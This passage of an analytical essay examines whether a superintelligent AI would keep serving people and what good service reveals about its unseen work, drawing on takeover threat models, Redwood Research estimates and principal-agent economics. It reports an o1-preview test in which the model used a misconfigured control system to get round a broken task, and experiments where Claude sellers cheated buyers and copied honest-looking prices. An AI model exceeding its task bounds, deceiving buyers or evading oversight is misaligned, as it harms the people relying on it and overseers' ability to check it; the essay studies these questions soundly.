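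An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Leaders of rival companies had meanwhile publicly opposed handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

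Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions faster, that would not justify giving up self-determination. This rejects the premise that good service makes a government worth obeying. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports that he opposes handing government to AI but distinguishes this from letting AI carry out particular tasks. He said that automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish can be worthwhile and in many cases will save lives. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, such as having AI develop more powerful AI on its own. He accused rival executives of repeating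 slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products. Axios stood by its report.

Both accounts can be true, since an employee and the chief executive can hold different opinions. Connor Williams (2026) rejects the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Williams considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh notes that Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", though expecting one doesn't mean favouring it. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Mills herself quotes Amodei saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans decide worse. On this evidence, the denial looks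 sincere as far as formal government is concerned. But everyone in the dispute also had a commercial reason to sound reassuring, since handover is, by Williams's account, very unpopular with the public, and Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public only the week before.

The distinction between tasks and government is clear for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination and can get out, but less clear for some things Amodei has discussed. According to Mills, Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. A society could also automate ten thousand tasks, each for a good reason, and leave its parliament with no important decisions. Castro quotes the historian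 Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Nobody would have voted to hand over control, and people would have lost the ability to judge decisions before they lost the formal power to object to them.

### Is there an alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but as far as he can tell, every alternative that people suggest is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He describes AI leaders' approach as "The Plan is No Plan" because, knowing that handover is unpopular, they talk about doing something democratic and hope that somebody, perhaps the AI, will work out the details.

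His example is the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop those becoming dangerous. Barak expects this to fail on the present course. The plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Competition makes the problem worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied to critics of handover that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because the organisations that do this succeed.

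*What Success Might Look Like* describes the sort of future that opponents of handover want. Alice owns a company whose AI works at a level she cannot understand, in an economy full of other superintelligences, yet she is meaningfully in control of it. She asks Bob, the AI that looks after her and carries out her plans, how research at the company is going. Alice may have the power to change what the company does and the wish to ask about it, but the answers she gets come from Bob, a copy of the core AI she would need to check.

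The best answer to Mowshowitz starts from the exception he himself makes, which is not building superintelligence yet. People have begun to draft this alternative. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several milder bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act. Amodei has also published a five-part plan for legislation in an essay on pacing the most advanced AI, which *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions.

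Handing over control requires this delay as much as the alternatives do. People cannot be confident that an AI is aligned without better methods of checking and enough time to use them, and Barak's plan requires the same two things. Until people have both, Alexander's argument lacks its fourth premise and gives no reason to hand over control. Once they have both, people who are still in control can choose a handover or try one for a limited term, whereas people who have already handed over control may not be able to reverse the decision.

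This answer does not refute Mowshowitz, because a delay has to hold in every country that could build such an AI, and most of the bills on ethanelasky's list fall short of a pause even in one country. Alexander's side can also fairly object that, during a delay, people would keep dying of diseases that an aligned superintelligence might have cured.

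## Whether an AI would keep serving people, and why

The case of the millionth assumes that an AI with immense resources keeps using a little of them to serve people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI with aims of its own would not, even if doing so took very little of its resources. If he is right, nobody would be left to oversee how it uses the rest.

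### A billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responds to technology enthusiasts who argue that superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce its energy by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the share of the sky that the Earth covers as seen from the Sun. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury group LVMH, is $77. Arnault could give any stranger $77 without noticing, but strangers don't get it because he has no particular wish to give it.

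Yudkowsky meant the comparison with Arnault narrowly. Arnault does spend money on things he cares about, and an AI that cared about people would likewise spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could live on 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. An AI could therefore serve people with a tiny share of its resources, but that is no reason to expect that it would.

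Yudkowsky compares people paying an AI for their sunlight to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. The sale works only if Arnault wants the cookie that much and can't get one for less elsewhere. Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the principle but points out that it assumes both sides go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work no longer always covered the cost of their hay, and some were sent to glue factories. If an AI can make more out of the Earth's sunlight than people can, it gains more by taking the sunlight than by trading for what people make with it.

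An AI with modest wants might leave the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI lived quietly in the woods on one solar panel would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on hard problems teaches it to persist. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program that had never started because of a fault in the test. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. This is good evidence that such training makes an AI persist within a task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want the whole Sun, since o1-preview had a set goal and reached it.

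Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, makes a related case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An indifferent AI could use both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as it got more energy out of living things than it spent collecting it. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, because they might build a second superintelligence, which could be a dangerous rival. Soares adds that most of the remaining horses are alive because some people like horses. Likewise, people's survival would depend on the AI liking to have them around, and he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In an interview with the podcast Bankless (2023), Yudkowsky compared this to running Windows 11 on a computer for only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

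### A trillionth of kindness

In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very faint preference for or against people would outweigh such small gains. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would give up far more than that for many causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

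Christiano continued the argument in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023). Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and he estimated that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. AI systems learn from human writing, and their trainers reward them for being kind, so he saw no good reason to be confident that they would care a million times less than humans do. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a conflict between AI systems, in which being a few days faster could decide who won.

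Yudkowsky and Soares answered at more length in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a little care helps only if it is the right kind. Suppose an AI has a slight wish for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them. In reply to an earlier version of this point, Christiano had said that people who tried to help another species and found that it hated their help would try something else. Decent people do behave that way, but this requires the helper to ask and to accept a refusal, so it already gives the weaker side some say.

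Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that an AI's kindness would survive much reflection. He suggested that an AI that thought hard about its values might decide to spend its resources on the best minds it could create instead of those that already exist. A commenter replied that an AI that started out kind would avoid any line of thought if it would find the outcome horrifying. Habryka answered that the outcome might horrify people but not the AI.

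Competition between AI systems might also remove the ones that care about people. An AI that uses a fraction *s* of its resources on people has less left for growth than a rival that uses none. If its growth rate is lower by the same fraction, it is *ns* doublings behind after the rival has doubled *n* times. With *s* at one millionth, the rival must double a million times to get one doubling ahead, and growing from a single atom to all the atoms in the observable universe takes fewer than 300 doublings. A delay at the start therefore matters much more than a small, steady use of resources. If industry doubles every month and sparing the Earth delays the caring AI by a month, it is immediately half the size of its rival. The share of its resources that people need is also largest at the start, while the AI is still small.

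This danger would shrink if the AI systems could all agree to spare people, since none would then fall behind the others by doing so. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego (2025), Beren Millidge described a force that might keep one system from winning outright. He said that in almost all ecosystems, a type that becomes common loses some of its advantage, much as political rivals band together against whoever is taking over. But a coalition of AI systems that kept one another in check need not include people.

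*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to combine these considerations. It gives an 85% chance that AI systems which had seized power against their developers' intentions would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It also gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the systems were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to such a minor priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, it estimates that about half of all people would die. A commenter who followed the same reasoning put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15%. Both this figure and the paper's 85% are guesses, because there are no data to settle the matter.

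*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes the future closest to one where an AI spends a millionth of its effort on people. It predicts that people will live very well on meagre resources but never regain power. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, but a mature AI would want nothing from people and so would have no reason to exploit them. People's comfort would then depend entirely on the AI caring about them slightly. A commenter thought this balance was very fragile, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out, and one that valued them a little more would give their opinions some weight.

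### Keeping people for what they produce

An AI that didn't care about people might still treat them tolerably out of self-interest. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own and produce. As long as people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then asks what could still restrain an AI too strong to punish.

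In one case there are several equally strong AIs, each with its own territory. The local AI can seize all the zinc in the first year and gain *S*. People then move some of their production to a rival's territory, which leaves the AI with a smaller amount, *s*, in every later year. Or it can take a moderate amount, *T*, every year, which is little enough that people stay. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI puts on next year's zinc compared with this year's. Restraint pays if

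*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI holds back as long as *δ* is at least one half. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, since it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan.

In the other case, one AI rules everywhere and people have nowhere to go. If it takes everything, they have no reason to keep producing as much, so its income still falls to *s* and the same condition applies. The AI then behaves like an autocrat who taxes his subjects moderately because he expects to rule them for a long time. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage production. Thompson adds that if it enslaved people, it would still give them food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output. This is much narrower than the service in the case of the millionth, because the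 AI would provide nothing to someone too old or ill to work again.

The model depends on the AI's income falling after it has taken everything. If machines produce zinc more cheaply than people do, the AI can seize the mines, run them itself and earn, say, 8 a year, more than the 6 it got from taxing people. The condition then requires *δ* to be at least 2, which is impossible, so no amount of patience protects people. A patient AI has more reason to seize the mines than an impatient one, because it gives more weight to the higher income in later years.

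Thompson's defence, in a footnote, relies on comparative advantage. The AI would leave zinc mining to people because its own thinking is more valuable on problems such as interstellar engineering. This argument holds only while running a mine would take up the AI's scarce capacity, and an AI that could build mining robots cheaply would not need people. For an AI that doesn't rely on human inputs, Thompson suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it does them, but by then they may have nothing it wants. His model is most useful for a transitional period in which AI is already very strong but still needs human work.

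### A mother's care

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposes giving AI something like a mother's instincts so that it cares about people. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reports a speech in which he predicted that any smart AI would soon want to stay alive and gain more control, so he thought people should give up trying to dominate it. He chose a mother's instincts because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected most AIs with these instincts to keep them even if they could remove them, because they would not want people to die. He also expects them to protect people from rogue AIs, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI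 that it's our mother*.

Hinton said he did not know how to build such an instinct (Entrepreneur). In September 2026 he said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not human well-being (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). A month later he raised a doubt close to Habryka's, about whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026).

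A columnist for TechCentral.ie (2026) called the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and self-sacrificing. The column also quotes Hinton's reason for preferring AI mothers to AI assistants, which is that people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Being unable to dismiss the AI is a serious drawback for oversight. A baby's control over its mother is also limited to its own needs. It can get her to feed it by crying, but it has no influence over what she does at work. Real children grow up and can eventually ask about her work too. According to one of Hinton's slides, the AI would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential", which might not be enough for them to understand the rest of what the AI does.

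### What each motive predicts

An AI might serve people because it cares about them, because it wants what they produce, because good service keeps them from interfering, or because training left it with the habit. All four motives can produce equally good service while people can still interfere, but they lead to different behaviour once people no longer can.

An AI that cares about people keeps serving them, but whether it lets them examine the rest of its work depends on how it cares about them. If it cares about what people want, and they want to know what it is doing, it has a reason to tell them. If it cares only about their comfort, it may withhold that information to avoid worrying them.

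If an AI serves people in exchange for their work, its service depends more on the value of that work than on people's power to interfere. Thompson's lone ruler feeds subjects who pose no threat to it, but it would stop when machines could do their work more cheaply, even if the subjects had done nothing to provoke it.

An AI that serves people only to avoid interference has no reason to continue once they are powerless. It might stop sooner if it found an easier way to make them harmless. Soares thought that killing people would be easier than watching them. A commenter on his post replied that several AI police officers for every human would use very little of the AI's total resources. If the AI could easily do either, its wish to avoid interference gives little assurance that it would keep people comfortable.

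Habits are the hardest to predict, because training shapes behaviour in situations where people are present and can respond. A habit of helping might last unchanged for centuries, or it might drift towards whatever satisfies it most easily. A commenter on the Redwood Research post imagined an AI that had learned to seek approval and ended up running crude simulations of people who praised its work all day.

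An AI could have several of these motives at once. If it cared about people slightly and also wanted to keep them from causing trouble, it might serve them lavishly while they still could, and afterwards give them only the little it would have given out of care alone.

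## What met needs reveal about everything else

An AI that serves people because it cares about them and one that serves them to keep them quiet can cook the same dinner. People who wonder about the remainder therefore need to know how much they can infer from being well fed, and a simple model gives a fairly exact answer. As before, *Nc* is the capacity it takes to meet everyone's satiable needs in full. If the AI spends an amount *x* on those needs, people's welfare *W*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

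*W* = *x*/*Nc* as long as *x* is below *Nc*, and *W* = 1 once *x* reaches it.

Below the threshold, people feel every cut. If they need 100 units and the AI has 120, putting 40 into a project of its own leaves 80 for them, and a fifth of their needs go unmet. If the AI grows to 100 million units, people's 100 units are a millionth of the total. It could spend the rest on curing every whale disease or on building weapons, or switch from one to the other overnight, and *W* would stay at 1.

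Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when extra information helps a principal who cannot watch the agent. One of his examples is a repairman whose effort keeps a machine running longer between breakdowns. The owner sees only how long the machine runs, and pays by that. Some breakdowns start in a component that the repairman cannot influence, so an owner who learns which component failed can write a contract that is better for both of them. Holmstrom proved that a signal is valuable in this way if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result already reveals. Write *r* for the result, *y* for the signal and *a* for the action. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of *r* and *y* splits into two factors,

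*f*(*r*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*r*, *y*) × *h*(*r*; *a*),

because the action then appears only alongside the result, and anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about the action from the signal.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the condition using the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under one action and under another. The same test applies to welfare. People are equally likely to be well fed whether the AI is curing whales or building weapons. The ratio is therefore 1, and they can't tell from their welfare which it is doing.

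The theorem also implies that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and use. A blurred photograph of Mercury is therefore more useful for judging the remainder than a perfect record of everybody's health. Holmstrom also discusses investigating only after a bad result, a common way to save money on supervision. This suits the machine's owner, since a lazy repairman causes more breakdowns. Above the threshold it would fail completely, because no use of the remainder would produce a bad result to prompt an investigation. Checks at random times would not have this weakness.

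### Harms that people would notice

All this assumes that the remainder doesn't interfere with meeting people's needs, but it could. Factories could warm the rivers until the fish died, or solar collectors could dim the sunlight over farmland. If undoing the harm takes an extra *h* units, full welfare requires *Nc* + *h*, and people's welfare would fall if the AI kept using only *Nc*. People would notice and could start asking questions.

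The AI could also make up for the harm by spending the extra *h*. Even if the harm doubled the effort needed to look after everyone, an AI that had been using a millionth of its capacity on people would then use two millionths, and nobody would go short. People could still learn something from the resources it takes to look after them. If the energy needed to feed everyone doubled in a year when the population had not grown, that would be a sign of possible trouble, even if the food itself seemed normal.

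Delay can also hide harm. An AI might use up something that people will need in eighty years, and their welfare would be perfect until then. By that time, the AI might be much harder to stop. Other harms never affect human needs at all. If the AI ran simulations of suffering minds, people's needs would still be met. Their needs would also still be met on the day the off switch stopped working.

People who are thriving can conclude that the rest of the AI's effort is not causing quick, nearby damage that the AI cannot or will not repair. This rules out many of the disasters they would fear most. But a larger AI can repair more damage, so people can probably rule out less as the AI grows.

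### What a year of good service is worth as evidence

People might still hope to learn about the remainder indirectly, from the AI's character. Perhaps an AI that would misuse its spare capacity is also more likely to neglect people. Call an AI good if people who understood its use of the remainder would approve, and bad if they would not. Suppose that people start out thinking the two equally likely. A good AI meets everyone's needs in a given year with probability 0.99. A bad one does so with probability 0.95, because service is so cheap that even a slight reason is enough. After a year of full service, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the probability that the AI is good at

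0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

A year of perfect care has raised people's belief that the AI is good by one percentage point. If care instead takes so much effort that a bad AI provides it with probability only 0.10, the same year raises their belief to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or about 0.91. The good AI behaves the same way in both cases, and people eat equally well. They learn more in the second case because most bad AIs would have failed to provide the care.

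People would learn a lot about an AI from a year of bad service, even if serving them takes little of its effort. Suppose they start out 50% confident that the AI is good, and that a good AI fails in 1% of years and a bad one in 5%. A failure would lower their confidence to about 17%, but the chance of seeing one in the first year is only 3%.

How much people learn by waiting depends on whether each year is a separate test. If the years were independent, the small differences would add up, and belief that the AI is good would reach 0.91 after about 56 good years, even with service that takes little of the AI's effort. But an AI that has settled on serving people, for whatever reason, does not decide again each year. If 95% of bad AIs and 99% of good ones adopt a policy of serving and keep to it, the first good year shows that this AI has such a policy, and a thousand more show only the same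 thing, so belief stays at 0.51. Reality would fall somewhere in between, since accidents do vary from year to year, but a long run without accidents is better evidence of competence than of good aims.

People learn something new about the AI from another year of met needs only if circumstances have changed enough that a bad AI might stop meeting them. If a volcanic winter meant that feeding everyone took a tenth of the AI's capacity, and the AI still fed everyone, people would learn more from that winter than from all the easy years before.

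In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described the same logic in the job market. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If a degree adds $100,000 to lifetime pay, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to $60,000 for an able student and $140,000 for a less able one, only able students will take it. The degree then identifies them, even if they learn nothing useful at university. If it cost every student $10, they would all take it, and employers could not use it to tell which applicants were able.

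For an AI with a million times the capacity it needs to look after people, providing a dinner is as weak a signal as the $10 degree, because a bad AI could do it just as easily as a good one. A better signal would be something a bad AI would lose far more by doing. For example, the AI could give people an off switch and let them see enough to know when to use it. A good AI would lose fairly little, because people who understood its work would mostly leave it running, but a bad AI could lose everything.

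If bad AIs would not serve people at all, as Yudkowsky expects of any AI that does not care about them, the 0.95 drops to 0, and a single good year makes people certain that the AI is good. But even an indifferent AI has a reason to serve people while they can still interfere, so the 0 applies only once they have lost that power, when it is too late to use the proof. Even then, a good year would prove only that the AI cared about people. An AI could be fond of people and meet their needs but be cruel to the minds it simulates, which would make it bad by the definition used here.

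### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge by drinking. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that the term has two senses. In the first, buyers can tell that the problem has gone but not whether they needed everything they paid for, as with a car repair. In the second, they know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna caught without harming dolphins.

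The AI's cooking is an experience good, meaning that people can judge it once they have eaten it. Its medicine is like car repair, where customers often can't tell even afterward whether they got the work they needed. People can't learn what the rest of the AI's effort does from the services they receive, just as they can't learn from eating tuna whether dolphins were harmed in catching it.

Sellers exploit buyers even in the easier case of repairs and medicine. Dulleck and colleagues mention an official American survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

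An experiment with 936 students tested what protects buyers. The students played sixteen rounds in groups of eight, with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had either a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could see which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed away got 1.6.

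Some groups played without protection, so sellers could give either treatment and charge for either. Under *liability*, sellers had to fix the problem. Under *verifiability*, they could charge only for the treatment they gave, so buyers knew what they had received but not whether it was what they needed. In some groups buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (*reputation*), choose among all four sellers (*competition*), or both. Efficiency in the table is the share of the possible gains from trade that the groups achieved.

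| Protection for buyers | Buyers who traded | Serious problems given the cheap treatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | none | 84% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Competition brought more buyers into the market without getting them better treatment. Verifiability alone did almost nothing, which matters for oversight because it let buyers detect what sellers did but not evaluate it. Hardly any sellers set prices that earned them the same margin on both treatments, which would have removed their reason to give the wrong one. In theory, honest sellers could have attracted buyers with such prices, and verifiability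 would have been enough. Detection seems to have been more useful to buyers who could also remember sellers and walk away from them, though even for them more than a third of serious problems got the cheap treatment.

Buyers responded to bad treatment when they noticed it. After a cure, they traded again in the next round 57% of the time, compared with only 32% after a failed treatment. But a seller who always gave the cheap treatment still satisfied every buyer with a minor problem. If a buyer initially thought the seller was equally likely to be honest or to always cheat, being satisfied should have made that buyer only two-thirds sure that the seller was honest. Even with no protection for buyers, some sellers were honest, and 27% gave the right treatment in all sixteen rounds.

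In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), people played one round of a similar game as buyers, with AI models as sellers. The AI, a version of Claude released in 2024, was instructed to earn as much as possible for its owner, and it gave the cheap treatment whenever the rules allowed. Buyers seem to have expected something like this. Without protection, 44% of them approached an AI seller, compared with 66% for a human one. Under liability, the figure was 78% for both.

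In one version, Erlei showed the AI 300 records from games between humans. Under verifiability, the AI then copied the prices human sellers use to show that they gain nothing by cheating. It attracted 67% of buyers, as many as human sellers did, and gave them all the cheap treatment. Buyers who had learned to judge honesty by other people's prices were wrong about the AI, because it could easily copy those prices.

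Buyers did much better when human sellers could choose an AI's goal and the experiment revealed that goal to buyers. Many sellers chose an AI that maximised the combined earnings of both sides, and these AIs drew customers away from selfish AIs and from human sellers. The improvement disappeared when buyers could not see the goal. Buyers could rely on the experimenter to report the goal truthfully, but outside a laboratory someone would have to inspect the AI to establish it.

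Letting AI buyers do the judging for people may not work well. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 act as both buyers and sellers in a market for sixteen rounds. Buyers stayed away at first. Prices then fell, and almost every buyer facing self-interested sellers traded from the fourth round on, although these sellers kept giving nearly everybody the cheap treatment. The buyers paid attention to the price and overlooked what the seller stood to gain by cheating. In markets where the sellers were self-interested and buyers could recognise them from earlier rounds, the four buyers together earned $55 on average, about half of the $102 they would have had by never buying anything.

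Sellers with no stated goal cheated almost as much. Sellers told to care about fairness or joint earnings mostly gave sufficient treatment, so the sellers' aims determined the treatment buyers got, and the buyers did little to enforce it. A buyer with different instructions, or a newer model, might be harder to fool. But these buyers saw their own earnings after every round and could work out when a treatment had failed, and people lack that kind of information about the rest of an AI's effort.

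Liability would be difficult to apply to the rest of the AI's effort. In these experiments, the software removed the option of leaving a problem unsolved, but a court would have to discover the failure and be strong enough to make the AI fix it. The court would also need to know what counts as a failure. That is clear when a seller is supposed to cure a buyer, but nobody has said what the machinery on Mercury is supposed to achieve.

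### Rewarding the part that people can see

When people can judge only part of an agent's work, rewarding that part can make the rest worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would work harder at teaching the basic skills tested, and might spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test cannot measure.

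In their model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one and cares only about the total effort, not how it is split. Moving an hour to the measured task raises the agent's pay without adding work, so even a small bonus leads the agent to put all its effort there. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the principal should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This could explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though the finish date is easy to check. A builder hurrying to meet the date might join the pipes badly. The argument assumes that agents will willingly do some work without a bonus, as many teachers and builders do.

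An AI company with little computing power to spare faces a similar choice. Customers can see how quickly and how well a model answers them, but not how much work the company puts into making it safe, so competition for customers can draw computing away from safety. This pressure nearly disappears when an AI needs only a millionth of its effort to serve people perfectly, because almost all of its effort is left for other things. But the AI may have no incentive to use the rest carefully. If it could make its machinery on Mercury safer for the Earth with extra effort, nobody would reward it for doing so or notice if it didn't.

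Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that do not require measuring the unmeasured task. One is to restrict what agents do on the side. They find that employers should be strictest when the main job is hard to measure, so a salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary. That rule would give a great deal of freedom to an AI whose service everyone can judge, but their reason for leniency does not apply to it. The official's private business harms the employer only by taking up time, while the rest of the AI's effort could harm people directly.

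The other remedy is to give easily measured tasks to one agent and hard-to-measure tasks to another. People could have one AI that cooks and heals, and a separate one, under much tighter limits, for everything else. They would then be less tempted to trust the second just because they liked the first. This would work only as long as they could keep the two apart.

Voters face a similar problem with governments. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, argue that a "visibility effect" leads governments to neglect essential public goods. A result is visible, in their sense, if voters can judge from it how able the government is. If a flood destroys a town and the government houses everyone within a week, voters can credit the government. If children in another town grow slightly healthier over ten years, voters can hardly tell whether the government, the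 parents or the weather deserves the credit. A government that wants to win elections therefore puts too much into disaster relief and too little into children's health.

*Democracy and Visibility* (Mani and Mukand, 2000), an earlier version of the argument, also explains why voters may not mind the neglect and why politicians compete over issues that make little difference to anyone's welfare. More democracy makes governments work harder but does not always improve the goods that voters find hard to judge. How well governments provide those goods can depend on what voters expect, so two similar countries might settle into quite different habits. This gives some hope that a public that expected regular accounts of the rest of an AI's effort from the start might go on getting them. But the argument depends on elections, and an AI that needs nobody's vote has no reason to meet the public's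 expectations, or even to favour the things the public can see.

### Can good service vouch for the rest?

People often trust a firm with something they cannot judge because it has treated them well in something they can. A family that has bought reliable cars from one maker for thirty years may buy its new electric model without much research, and that is usually a good decision. If such trust is sensible, people might reasonably trust an AI with the rest of its effort because it has fed and healed them so well.

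Klein and Leffler (1981) explain in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that reputation keeps a seller honest if the profit it would lose on future sales is worth more than what it could gain by cheating now. The price therefore has to be high enough above cost for the seller to have something to lose. Suppose a bakery makes $20,000 a year more than it needs to stay in business, and values each year's profit at 0.9 times the profit of the year before. Its future profits are worth 20,000 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or $180,000, so it will not put sawdust in the bread for any smaller gain, provided its customers would find out and leave. MacLeod, in a review of how reputation and the law enforce contracts, finds that how well this works depends heavily on what is for sale. It works for bread because customers learn how good the bread is when they eat it.

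A firm can also stake its reputation in one product on the quality of another. In 1982 Coca-Cola put its name on a diet cola, Diet Coke, which it had not done with its earlier one, Tab. If Diet Coke had been horrible, drinkers might have thought less of ordinary Coke as well. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) models the established product as a bond, a sum the firm forfeits if the new product turns out to be bad. If the bond is large enough, only a firm with a good new product will risk it, so buyers can trust the shared name before trying the new product. Rasmusen (2016) provides some evidence that buyers do turn away from the established product, describing a case in which a well-known brand's new product failed and people who had been buying the original then bought less of it.

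Later work makes the signal look weaker. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Linking Reputations*, finds that a shared brand can show buyers that two products are likely to be of similar quality, but can never fully certify that the quality is high. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, a firm that uses one brand for several products may still choose to make bad ones. Sridhar Moorthy found that a shared name hardly works as a signal when it is cheaper than launching a new one. Wernerfelt (2012) replied in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* that sharing a name must have substantial hidden costs, since so many managers told him they did it to send a signal. Moorthy and Wernerfelt agree that a signal is weak when it costs little to send. For the same reason, a dinner that takes a millionth of the AI's capacity is very weak evidence.

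All these models assume that buyers eventually find out what they bought and can then punish the seller if it was bad. Likewise, an AI's good service could be evidence of how it uses the rest of its effort only if people could discover misuse of that effort and punish it. Let *q* be the probability that they discover a misuse, *L* what the AI loses if they do, and *G* what it gains from the misuse. The risk to its reputation restrains the AI only if *qL* is greater than *G*.

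An AI company that depends on its customers' money might satisfy this condition, since its secrets sometimes leak. If an AI spends only a millionth of its effort on people's needs, *q* could be close to zero because good dinners don't help people discover anything about Mercury, and *L* could be close to zero because the AI loses nothing if they refuse to eat.

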